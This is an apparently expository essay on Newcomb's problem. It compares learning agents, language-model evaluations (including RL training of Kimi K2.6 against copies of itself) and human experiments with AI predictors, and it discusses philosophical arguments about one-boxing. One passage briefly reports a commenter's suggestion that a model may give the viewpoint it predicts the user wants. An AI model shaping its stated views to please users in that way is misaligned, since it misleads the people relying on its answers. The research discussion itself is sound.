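When p is above 0.55, 20p − 11 is positive, so every increase in x raises the policy value and the agent should always take one box. Below 0.55 it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every policy averages $5.50. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold, since the sure $1 is a tenth of the possible $10. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing averages $9 and always two-boxing averages $2.

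Aryal and colleagues ran the agent at a range of accuracies and averaged its rewards over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the reward that the formula predicts. They report that the same approach also finds the best policy in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, including cases where the best policy is a mixture.

They say that in the Newcomb setting "there is nothing to be learned". The agent's beliefs don't change during the run, so repeating the episode only improves the estimate of its average reward. At an accuracy of 0.9, a one-boxer gets either $10 or nothing in each episode, and the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about $0.10.

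This predictor bases its prediction on the agent's policy, so by Bell and colleagues' theorem, a learner that estimates action values and keeps exploring could settle only on two-boxing, even if the predictor were perfectly accurate. The two agents agree in these experiments partly because they faced different predictors. If the calculating agent had the rules of the undersea game, it would repair when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.75, as the learner does. The learner would lose much of its reason to one-box in the calculating agent's environment.

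### Whether it one-boxes for the correct reason

Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason". They contrast it with causal decision theory, which takes both boxes, and with evidential decision theory, which takes one. In their view, evidential decision theory misrepresents the causal structure and can go wrong in similar cases.

The claim correctly describes what the program contains. In the program's model, the policy influences the forecast but the drawn action doesn't, as in the environment itself. Unlike the learner Kosoy describes, the agent doesn't believe that taking one box causes the money to be there.

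However, the experiment is weak evidence that infra-Bayesianism explains the agent's choices. The theory's distinctive step is the third, in which the agent prepares for the worst of several hypotheses. An agent that knows the whole structure of the problem has only one hypothesis, so its worst-case expected reward is just its expected reward. Any program that maximized expected reward over policies, using the same formula for f, would make the same choices.

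The comparison with causal decision theory also conflates choosing before the forecast with choosing after it. The agent in the experiment submits its policy before the environment makes the forecast, and a causal decision theorist choosing a policy at that stage would also choose one-boxing. The dispute is about what to do after the forecast, when this agent does not reconsider the action drawn from its policy.

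Evidential decision theory gives the same answer if its options are whole policies, since the expected average reward is 10p given that the agent always one-boxes and 11 − 10p given that it always two-boxes. All three methods therefore switch at p = 0.55, so you can't tell from an agent's rewards which one it is using. A problem like XOR blackmail would be more informative, because if the blackmailer foresees the action, an evidential decision theorist who has received the letter pays, while an agent that compares whole policies refuses.

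The agent's reason for its choice also depends on its designers describing the predictor accurately. Suppose they state an accuracy of 0.9 but the predictor is no better than chance. The agent takes one box and averages $5, when two-boxing would average $6. It never stops doing this, because its rewards don't change its beliefs. If they state 0.5 and the predictor is perfect, the agent takes both boxes every time and earns $1 instead of $10. The undersea learner would detect either mistake from its rewards.

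### Separating prior belief from accumulated reward

An observer who sees only a long series of one-boxing choices can't tell which kind of agent made them. Three tests help tell the two kinds apart, and an unannounced change serves as a control. The table gives the expected results for an action-matching predictor that starts out accurate enough that one-boxing earns more on average than two-boxing.

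| Test | Learner without the rules | Agent with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | Follows its starting estimates, or breaks a tie | Takes one box |
| Opposite starting values | Ends up one-boxing either way, if it keeps exploring | Follows whichever accuracy its designer stated |
| Announced fall in accuracy | Changes only after losses | Changes at once |
| Unannounced fall in accuracy | Changes only after losses | Never changes |

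The simplest test is to look at what the agent chooses before its first reward, because rewards in this task can't have influenced that choice. One first choice could be luck, and each copy of the agent makes only one, so the observer needs many fresh copies.

In the second test, the experimenter trains two copies with opposite starting values and the same predictor. If they end up behaving alike, the rewards determined the outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learner that counts only the current round's reward keeps 90% of an action's starting value after trying it once and about 0.5% after 50 tries. Starting values can last much longer if exploration stops or the rewards carry little information.

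Aryal and colleagues provide an example of the second possibility in a different task. Their agents chose repeatedly between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In risky worlds, the option with the higher probability also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance was about 1% and that a run lasted 100 choices. When 99% of worlds were risky, a learner that started out 99% confident of the risk had a median expected loss of 9.6 compared with the best policy, but one that started out 99% confident that there was no risk lost about 610. A learner that takes the dangerous option 100 times has a better than one in three chance of never seeing the large loss, so in many runs the rewards did nothing to correct the starting belief.

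In the third test, the undersea game has run for a long time at an accuracy of 0.9, and the experimenter announces that the accuracy will be 0.5 from now on. Repairing now averages −3,000 and not repairing −2,000. An agent that was given the rules recalculates with the new figure and stops repairing immediately. A learner that counts only the current round does not use the announcement. Its estimate for repairing starts near −2,200 and has to fall below −2,800, which takes about 13 more repairs on average at a learning rate of 0.1. A learner that averages its whole past and chooses not to repair 5% of the time would need roughly another 6,000 rounds to switch if the game had already run for 10,000.

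Many agents will fall between these two. An agent might start with a belief about the predictor's accuracy and revise it as forecasts succeed or fail. Suppose it starts at 0.9 in the $1 and $10 problem and gives this belief the weight of ten observed forecasts. If the predictor is tossing a coin, the agent's estimate falls below 0.55 after about 70 episodes. If the belief has the weight of a hundred forecasts, this takes about 700. An experimenter can therefore measure how firmly an agent holds its prior belief by changing the predictor without announcing it. The method also suits human players, who bring their own beliefs about the predictor to the first round.

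Reward may still have played a part when an agent responds immediately to an announcement, because earlier rewards may have taught it to read the stated rules and calculate from them. The test shows what the behaviour depends on now, but explaining how that dependence arose requires looking at the agent's training history.

### What language models start with

A language model learns to continue text that includes discussions of Newcomb's problem, so it can produce the main arguments for one-boxing and for two-boxing before anyone rewards it for choosing a box. The undersea learner had no comparable knowledge when it started.

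*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a post from June 2025, describes an informal test in which every model chose one box. A commenter on the post thought the wording of the answers suggested where they came from. Some models called the predictor "Omega" and framed the choice as one between causal and evidential decision theory, as people do on LessWrong, an internet forum where decision theory is popular. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. Philosophers lean toward two-boxing, so a model's first answer may depend on whose discussions it was trained on.

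The post also mentions pilot results in which models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma than to take one box. The two problems have a similar structure, so a model that had worked out a general rule would probably apply it to both. If the results hold up, some of the one-boxing may be a remembered answer to a famous puzzle.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, from early 2026, came close to running the announcement test. It asked seven models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. It then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000.

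With that payoff, the accuracy threshold rises to about 0.9995, so at an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing averages about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Gemini kept its answer but became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again. Grok calculated nearly the same two averages as DeepSeek but still preferred one-boxing.

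No reward came between the two questions, so the models that switched were responding to the new payoffs. The models that didn't switch are harder to interpret. They may have repeated a familiar conclusion, but the question didn't specify the predictor's accuracy, and one-boxing still wins by a dollar if the predictor is perfect, which is the comparison Claude made. The models could also see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged consistency. The results come mostly from single conversations, and the author warns that the wording may have influenced them. A better version would state the accuracy, ask each question in a new conversation, and repeat it many times.

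These answers don't isolate the effect of the training text either. Companies also train their models with rewards, often based on human ratings, and the post lists this as another possible explanation. Comparing the same model before and after the reward training would help separate the two.

Two larger question sets are available for such comparisons. According to Epoch AI, DTBench contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 about the model's own attitude, so researchers can check whether a model that changes its attitude has also become worse at the theory. The other set appears in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which studies how well researchers can shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, without any reward. The set's instructions describe one-boxers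 as people who trust the predictor and care about long-term outcomes, and two-boxers as sceptics who want immediate rewards. But a causal decision theorist can trust the predictor completely and still take both boxes, and a one-shot problem has no long term. A model may therefore score as a one-boxer on these questions only because it is patient or trusting.

A measure of similarity between models could serve as the announced accuracy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures similarity as the share of Newcomb-like questions on which two models give the same answer. Two models answering at random would agree on about 34% of the questions. An experimenter could tell a model that its opponent agrees with it 95% of the time, then change the figure to 40% and see whether the model's choice changes before it has lost anything.

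### Training a language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, tested whether rewards could change a model's starting tendency. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In the basic version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Adding 1 to each payoff and multiplying by 5 gives 10, 5, 15 and 0, the payoffs in the rescaled undersea game. Some prompts raised the lone defector's payoff to 10.

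The prompts never used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb". Some told stories about rival shopkeepers or climbers. Others asked for a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperation. Kimi still reliably recognized the structure, so disguising the problem didn't remove the effect of prior exposure.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The experimenters scored every answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. If a proportion c of a large group cooperates, the scores in the basic version are

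cooperate: 2c − 1

defect: 2c.

Defecting scores 1 more than cooperating at every cooperation rate c, so training favours it. But the group's average score is c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c, which equals c. At 90% cooperation, defectors score 1.8, cooperators score 0.8, and the group averages 0.9. As training makes defection more common, the average falls towards zero.

The model draws each of the 16 answers separately, from the same probabilities. This makes the other answers equivalent to a predictor that reads the agent's policy. According to the research note, defecting is like taking the second box when the predictor fills the first box with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of one-boxing. With the same payoffs, the undersea learner moved towards the cooperative choice, because there the other party's move matched the action the learner took.

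Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers. The published samples of Kimi's reasoning show that the rewards changed which of two arguments it followed. In an answer from the first step, to a story about two market stalls, Kimi sets out the dominance argument for cutting the price, then argues that an identical copy will choose the same way and decides to hold the price. In the answer from step 70, it also mentions the identical copy, but it follows the dominance argument and cuts the price.

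The change carried over to questions outside the training task. When asked for the correct decision theory, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. On DTBench's attitude questions, Kimi switched from the evidential answer to the causal one on 24 questions and the other way on two. Seven of those 24 questions were about predictors, and only three were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so a general loss of competence probably doesn't explain the change.

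Kimi kept much of its initial tendency to agree with evidential decision theory. The 24 changes less the two reversals leave a net shift of 22 answers, about 32% of those that had agreed only with that theory. On one question that mentions the LessWrong survey and asks which of the two theories the model agrees with more, Kimi chose causal decision theory in 11.8% of samples before training and 25.4% afterwards, so it still usually chose the evidential theory. The rewards strongly affected Kimi's behavior in the training task but had less effect on its answers about decision theory in general.

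Defection alone wouldn't show that the model had adopted causal reasoning. In this game, evidential decision theory's advice depends on what a player believes about its own probability of cooperating. A player who knows that probability learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, and should defect. If it is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects, cooperating is evidence of a payoff of 1 and defecting of a payoff of 0, so it should cooperate. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. The expected payoffs are then

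cooperate: 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

defect: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3,

and it should defect again. An evidential decision theorist who kept a record of its own choices over many episodes would therefore lose its reason to cooperate, even if no reward ever changed its values. The answers to the abstract questions are better evidence of a shift towards causal decision theory than the defection is.

One commenter objected that even those answers may not reveal a preference, because a model can produce many viewpoints and may give the one it predicts the user wants. The experimenters can partly address this by asking the same questions before and after training, since the expected audience stays the same. Training could still have changed which viewpoint Kimi adopts when a question looks like game theory.

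The note reports training in only one direction. A second run could reward each answer with the total earned by both players, which would favour cooperation in the basic version because the total is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when one does and 0 when neither does. If Kimi then moved towards evidential decision theory on the abstract questions, the rewards would clearly be the cause. If it moved towards causal decision theory again, the likelier cause would be something both runs share, such as thousands of repetitions of the dominance argument.

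## People who choose once and people who play many rounds

Someone who plays Newcomb's problem in an experiment knows the rules from the start, like the calculating agent in the previous section. If there is more than one round, they can also learn from their payoffs, as the undersea learner did. Most experiments have had people choose only once, so we know much more about people's first choices than about what they learn over many rounds.

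### Answers to a single hypothetical choice

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the older results. Of the 652 readers who answered Gardner's column, 74% said they would take one box. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants did. Shafir and Tversky (1992) described the predictor as a computer program that worked from an existing database, so that nobody would think their choice could change the earlier forecast. Of their 40 participants, 65% still took one box.

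Shafir and Tversky argue in *Thinking through uncertainty* that people who face an unknown often fail to think through each possibility. Many of their subjects defected in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. A one-boxer may be doing the same thing if they would take both boxes after learning what was in the opaque one, whether it was full or empty.

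The newer studies in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* show how easily the answer changes. The share of participants who one-boxed fell from 84.8% in the first study to 33.7% in the second. Between the two, the experimenters added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine collects its information before the game show starts, recruited from a different website, and asked four comprehension questions instead of two. The original two questions covered only correct forecasts, and the new ones were meant to cover wrong forecasts as well. The experimenters suspect that the new questions mattered most, because thinking about a wrong forecast makes it obvious that the money is already there or not.

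Each study excluded about 71% of its recruits for failing attention checks or getting a comprehension question wrong, so the percentages describe a careful minority. The percentages also make it hard to speak of people's natural starting belief about Newcomb's problem, since a few words in the instructions may be enough to turn a large majority into a minority.

### A guaranteed dollar and a possible three

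*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the tasks with real money, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $3 or nothing. Participants also received $3 for taking part, which took about 15 minutes.

Study 1 had 200 participants, each of whom chose once. The experimenters told half of them that an AI system had predicted their choice and that the opaque box held $3 only if it had predicted one-boxing. The other half read that a random picker wheel had determined the contents, with the same payoffs. Everyone had to pass a comprehension check. The instructions said that nothing could change the contents and gave no information about the AI's accuracy.

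The program in the AI condition always "forecast" one-boxing without making any real prediction, so everyone who took one box received $3 and everyone who took both received $4. In that condition, 41 of 100 people one-boxed, compared with 26 of 100 in the wheel condition. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 28, so Study 1 alone gives only a rough idea of its size.

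In the wheel condition, the result has no connection with the choice, so taking the extra dollar is the better option under both causal and evidential decision theory. About a quarter of the participants gave it up anyway, perhaps because they misunderstood the task or liked the gamble. Without the wheel condition for comparison, all 41 one-boxers in the AI condition might have seemed to be responding to the forecast.

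Study 2 repeated the experiment with 601 people and found a larger difference. When the AI was only a label, 45.0% one-boxed. Another group first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot asked about their purchases and their attitude to risk, then claimed to know what they would do next. In this group 42.0% one-boxed, so the conversation made no detectable difference. With a random generator, 15.3% one-boxed, whether or not they had first watched some trial draws. Combining both studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI description multiplied the odds of one-boxing (the chance of taking one box divided by the chance of taking both) by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70.

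They also report that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both figures describe the same average loss of about 43 cents per person, because about 43% of the people in the AI conditions gave up a dollar. That loss is 10.7% of the $4 a two-boxer gets when the box is full and 42.9% of the $1 a two-boxer gets when it is empty.

Study 3 replaced the boxes with three everyday stories and paid participants the same amount whatever they answered. In one story, a company has already decided whether to make a job offer, based on a forecast of whether the applicant will interview elsewhere. The applicant must now accept or decline another interview. Across the stories, 303 participants made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing in 10.6% of cases without a forecast, 26.7% with a forecast by an AI and 36.6% with a forecast by human experts, so whatever makes people one-box isn't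 specific to AI.

### What one-boxers believed about the AI

With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value only if the predictor's accuracy is above about 66.7%, compared with 50.05% when the opaque box may hold $1 million. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made. Their estimates averaged 62.1% without the conversation and 62.9% with it. At an accuracy of 62%, the expected value is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing, so someone with the average belief should take both boxes under either theory.

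The one-boxers' estimates did not differ significantly from the two-boxers', so stronger belief in the AI doesn't seem to explain their choice. But the question was a little too narrow to settle this. A one-boxer who answers "80 times out of 100" may think that the AI can tell one-boxers from two-boxers, which would support taking one box, or that it predicts one-boxing for nearly everybody, which would not.

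Naito and Shirado propose a second ingredient, which they call internal coherence. People form an expectation of what they will do, assume that the AI has predicted this expectation, and then treat their actual choice as bound to match it. Someone who reasons this way sees only two possible outcomes: taking one box and getting $3, or taking both and getting $1. Naito and Shirado call the combination "predictive binding".

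They tested the idea by fitting several models to the choices in Study 2. In the causal model, people treat the forecast as independent of their final choice, so two-boxing always looks better by a dollar. In the evidential model, they treat their choice as revealing what the AI predicted, so one-boxing looks better when accuracy is above 2/3. A mixture of the two fit best, though only slightly better than the evidential model alone. The estimated share of evidential reasoning was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the probability that the share is really higher with the AI is about 83%. The data therefore give reasonable support to the view that some people reasoned evidentially, and weaker support to the view that the AI made them do so more.

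The participants' personal characteristics explained little. Belief in free will or determinism had no detectable connection with the choice. People who knew more about AI and people who liked taking risks were more likely to one-box.

### Five rounds with feedback

Study 4 is the only part of the project that repeats the choice. Its 201 participants played five rounds of the version of the task without a conversation. In each round they chose, estimated the AI's accuracy, and said which choice they thought was more rational. They then saw the AI's forecast, their own choice and the money they had made.

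The experimenters again fixed the forecasts. For 100 participants the AI forecast one-boxing in every round, and for the other 101 it forecast two-boxing in every round. The participants didn't know this. The payoffs in any one round were therefore:

| | AI always forecasts one-boxing | AI always forecasts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes paid $1 more in every round for both groups. Participants received the average of their five results, so one-boxing once reduced the final payment by only 20 cents.

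In the group whose box was always empty, the share of one-boxers fell from 51.5% in the first round to about 31% in the fifth. In the group whose box was always full, it stayed about level. Naito and Shirado estimated that the odds of one-boxing in the full-box group changed by a factor of 1.02 per round. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.89 to 1.18, is compatible with a moderate rise or fall over five rounds. The factor for the empty-box group was 0.72 times as large, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.88, so the odds in that group fell by about a quarter each round.

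The experimenters randomly assigned people to the two groups, gave both groups the same instructions, and found no significant difference between them in the first round. So the later difference comes from the feedback, since boredom or growing familiarity with the task would have affected both groups.

Naito and Shirado also report that the AI's apparent accuracy in the empty-box group rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, which they describe as a self-fulfilling dynamic. But the AI always forecast two-boxing in that group, so its accuracy was the share of people who two-boxed, and it rose because one-boxing fell. If people were matching their behaviour to the forecasts they saw, one-boxing should also have risen in the full-box group, and there is no sign that it did.

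They also conclude that people keep believing in the AI after it fails repeatedly. In the last round, the share of one-boxers in the empty-box group was still twice the 15.3% found with the random generator in Study 2, and these one-boxers still rated the AI's accuracy above chance. The comparison is loose, because the people in Study 2 chose once, with a whole dollar at stake, and nobody played five rounds with a random generator. Participants making their fifth choice had also seen only four forecasts, and those who had taken both boxes in an earlier round had seen the AI predict correctly.

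### Payoffs, accuracy or influence

At least three things could explain why one-boxing fell in one group but not in the other. Participants may have learned which choice pays more, changed their minds about the AI's accuracy, or tried to influence its later forecasts and given up when this failed.

The full-box group didn't move towards two-boxing, as both groups should have if people learned by trying both options and comparing the payoffs, since two-boxing paid $1 more in each group. But people may learn from payoffs without comparing them. Suppose someone expects about $2 from one-boxing and $1.50 from two-boxing, and changes these expectations only after seeing a result. If one-boxing keeps paying $3, they have no reason to try two-boxing and never receive the $4 it would pay. If one-boxing pays nothing, their expectation for it soon falls below $1.50 and they switch. The same thing happened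 to the learners in Bell and colleagues' analysis when exploration stopped. This way of learning reproduces both results of Study 4, although the feedback also allowed people to work out what the other choice would have paid.

Changing beliefs about accuracy would have a more complicated effect. Suppose a participant starts with an estimate of 62% and gives it the weight of ten observed forecasts. Four correct forecasts raise the estimate to about 73%, and four wrong ones lower it to about 44%. If this participant takes one box whenever the estimate is above 2/3, the consequences depend on the group:

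- With a box that is always full, one-boxers see the AI succeed and carry on, while two-boxers see it fail and carry on too.
- With a box that is always empty, one-boxers see the AI fail and become readier to take both boxes. Two-boxers see it succeed and become readier to take one.

This would explain why one-boxing stayed level in the full-box group. In the empty-box group, it predicts that people would switch in both directions, but the published shares show only the net change. Counting the switches each way would help separate this explanation from learning by payoff, which gives two-boxers who are content with their payoff no reason to change. The accuracy estimates that participants gave in every round could also help by showing whether those who switched had first changed their opinion of the AI. It would still be hard to show that the change of opinion caused the change in choices,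 because the feedback about the AI came with the money.

The instructions didn't rule out a predictor that learned from earlier rounds. If the AI copied the previous choice, one-boxing would cost $1 now and add $3 to the next box, so even a causal decision theorist who suspected this would have a good reason to one-box. The plan would appear to work in the full-box group and fail in the empty-box group, so this explanation also fits the overall pattern. It can't explain why anyone who knew the fifth round was the last would one-box in that round, since there was no later forecast to influence.

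Study 4 shows that feedback changes choices within five rounds, so people's starting beliefs don't fix their behaviour. It rules out the idea that everyone compared the two payoffs and followed the result. It can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because they all predict that one-boxing lasts longer when the box is full.

Small changes to the design could separate them. The experimenters could tell participants that the AI had made all five forecasts before the first round, so they would have no reason to try to influence it. Other participants could watch people play before choosing for themselves, so that they learned how accurate the AI was without receiving any rewards. Hiding the forecasts would achieve nothing, because participants could work out the forecast from any of the four possible payments. A third group could play five rounds with a random generator that happened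 to leave the box empty each time. Any fall in one-boxing in that group could not come from doubts about a predictor. But if only 15% took one box at the start, the rate could not fall much.

### A forecast based on mouse movements

None of these studies involved a program that could predict anything, but an earlier experiment came closer. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) recorded how participants moved the mouse while they read the explanation of the task and while they decided. From these movements, the researchers could predict 73% of decisions before people made them. Their phrase "the actual decision" suggests that each person chose once, but they don't state the number of choices, the number of participants, the payoffs, or whether the prediction determined what was in the box.

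The consistency of a person's movements before and during the decision was related to how long they took to respond. Tabatabaeian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were undecided and drawn towards both options.

If the predictor really works, one-boxers can earn more on average than two-boxers, as the expected-value argument says. In Naito and Shirado's studies, a one-boxer always earned a dollar less than they would have earned by taking both boxes, and one-boxers as a group earned less than two-boxers facing the same fixed forecast. If a program predicted both one-boxers and two-boxers with 73% accuracy and filled the boxes accordingly, one-boxers in the $1 and $3 game would average $2.19 and two-boxers $1.81. The box would still be full or empty before anyone chose, so the dominance argument would also apply, and even this modestly accurate predictor would produce the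 conflict Nozick described.

However, an overall accuracy of 73% doesn't guarantee this, because the relevant figure is Lewis's average of the accuracies for the two choices. In the poll of Gardner's readers, a program that predicted one-boxing for everyone would have been right 74% of the time, but every two-boxer would have found a full box.

People would also need many rounds to learn from their own payoffs that one-boxing earns more on average against such a predictor. Even if the predictor were 73% accurate for both choices, the average payoffs would differ by only 38 cents, while payoffs for the same choice can differ by $3. A person would have to make each choice about 100 times before the gap between the averages reached twice its standard error. After five rounds, any difference they saw would mostly reflect luck. In a hundred rounds, some people would probably discover that they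 could move the mouse towards one option and then choose the other.

### Small stakes and doubts about the boxes

The small sums may have raised or lowered the rate of one-boxing. A dollar is small enough to give up out of curiosity, and in Study 4 the amount was only 20 cents. But the opaque box held only three times as much as the transparent one, while in the original problem it may hold a thousand times as much. Many people who wouldn't risk a dollar for three might leave $1,000 behind for a million. So the one-boxing rates in these studies are a poor guide to what the same people would do in Nozick's version.

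A more serious difficulty is that participants had only the experimenters' word that the contents were fixed. Someone who suspected that the program filled the box after they clicked would have an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Comprehension checks can't remove this doubt, since a sceptic can understand the instructions and answer every question correctly without believing them. The accuracy estimates don't reveal it either, because a program that filled the box afterwards would also match people's choices. Sceptics would have been right to distrust part of what they read, as no AI had predicted anything. An experimenter could seal the forecast in an envelope or publish an encrypted copy before the choice, and let participants check it afterwards.

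Naito and Shirado do not regard one-boxing as irrational, since it can maximise expected utility for someone who thinks that the forecast and the choice are correlated. Philosophers disagree about whether people *should* think about the choice this way, and counting people's choices can't settle the question. For example, around one in four participants in Study 1 gave up a dollar to a random wheel, which no decision theory recommends.

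## Whether results from many episodes can answer the one-shot question

If a predictor foresees both choices well, people who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both. This follows from the description of the problem. Two-boxers accept it but deny that it makes one-boxing the rational choice. Training rewards are averages of the same kind, so the same objection applies to them.

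*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) sets out conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. One is that the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, which an outside observer can check from the frequencies in past episodes. Another is that the chooser cares only about the money from the present episode and has no wish to influence later forecasts or other people's winnings. Neal thinks this probably means that nobody should take part twice. The chooser can learn from a long record how accurate the predictor is, but still has to decide what that accuracy implies for the choice.

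### Why one-boxers are richer

One-boxers sometimes ask two-boxers, if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." He argues that the predictor had reserved the million for people it expected to choose irrationally, so the two-boxers' opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and taking only that box would have left them with nothing.

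The reply applies to training rewards too. Suppose an action-matching predictor with an accuracy of 99% sets the box's contents before the agent acts, and the agent takes each option 1,000 times. The box is full in about 990 of the one-boxing episodes and about 10 of the two-boxing ones, so one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The averages differ because the box was usually full when the agent one-boxed and empty when it two-boxed. But if we compare only episodes with a full box, or only those with an empty one, two-boxing paid $1,000 more. The record is therefore consistent with the two-boxer's claim that, whatever a given box already contains, two-boxing pays more.

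Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this defence. He wanted everyone to agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he found that one-boxers can consistently deny this.

His argument imagines a predictor who changes sides. It announces that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to make whichever choice evidential decision theory condemns, and everyone trusts its forecasts. This turns out to be impossible:

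- If the theory condemned one-boxing, one-boxers could expect a million, so the theory would recommend one-boxing.
- If the theory condemned two-boxing, two-boxers could expect a million, so it would recommend two-boxing.
- If it condemned neither, the predictor would never leave a million. Two-boxing would then be better by $1,000, and the theory would condemn one-boxing after all.

A predictor can therefore richly reward evidentially irrational choices only when the chooser doesn't expect the reward. One-boxers can still treat foreseeable riches as a sign of rational choice, and two-boxers can still deny this, a disagreement Lewis called a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) defends the same verdict. If that verdict is right, a longer training run doesn't help settle the disagreement, because it only gives a more precise estimate of an average that neither side disputes.

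### When earnings do reveal good choices

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells tries to say when earnings are a good guide to the quality of decisions. He describes a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets $1,000. Green makes better decisions but earns less because of worse opportunities. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same, with a feature of the brain in place of eye colour.

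Wells's characters play for many months, but he stipulates that they forget each round and always believe they are making a one-off decision. Their long-run winnings are the total from separate single choices. A learning agent, by contrast, remembers what each round taught it. In Bluecomb, it would learn to take both boxes, because its eye colour stays the same and so do the contents of the boxes. If its eyes are blue, it gets $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both. One-boxing looks better only to someone who compares different agents. With an action-matching predictor, one-boxing can look better even in the learner's own episodes, because the boxes are filled differently when it chooses differently.

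To make earnings a fair test, Wells wants everyone to have the same opportunities. In his example, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. People can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who buy it lose $2,000. Since both groups had the same opportunities, the difference in earnings shows who chose well.

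He then adds a predictor and a light. The predictor forecasts whether the person will buy the box. It turns the light on if the box holds the check and it forecast "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and it forecast "buy". In the other two cases, it tosses another coin to set the light. The person may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the average results after looking are:

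| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends buying whatever the light shows, even though buying can't improve what is in the box. Someone who looks and then buys loses $2,000 on average. An evidential decision theorist who foresees this pays the fee, takes the box for free without looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. All of them had the same chance of getting the check, so Wells concludes that in this case evidential decision theory is at fault for its followers' worse results.

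A learner that estimates action values and counts the rewards from both stages would do no better than the evidential decision theorist. If the predictor foresaw its actions, the learner's estimates would approach the figures in the table, and it would learn to buy after looking. It would then learn that paying to avoid the light costs less, and would lose $1,000 every round. As in XOR blackmail, the learner would learn from thousands of rewards to make a choice that leaves it poorer than a policy it could have followed from the start.

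This counts against evidential decision theory, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that compares whole policies takes the free box here and still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) has a two-boxer propose instead that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with.

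### Choosing what the experiment varies

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks decision theorists should judge their proposals by results, much as researchers test a drug. Those researchers vary the treatment, which is the independent variable, keep other influences constant and measure recovery. Decision theorists would instead use thought experiments in which the results follow from the description of the problem. Greene thinks disagreements about Newcomb's problem are mostly about what the independent variable is.

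One experiment varies the act. It starts when the person can choose between the boxes, so everything that the act cannot affect stays fixed, including what is in the opaque box. The other varies the decision theory a person uses. It starts when the person can adopt a theory, which is before the forecast, so the contents of the box are among the effects. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

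| What varies | Opaque box | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act, after the forecast | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 for two-boxing |
| The act, after the forecast | Empty | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 for two-boxing |
| The decision theory, before the forecast | Follows the theory | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 for one-boxing |

Both experiments measure real causal effects. Greene also allows for an evidential experiment, which compares the average returns to the two acts without controlling for the forecast. It favours one-boxing, but it measures a correlation.

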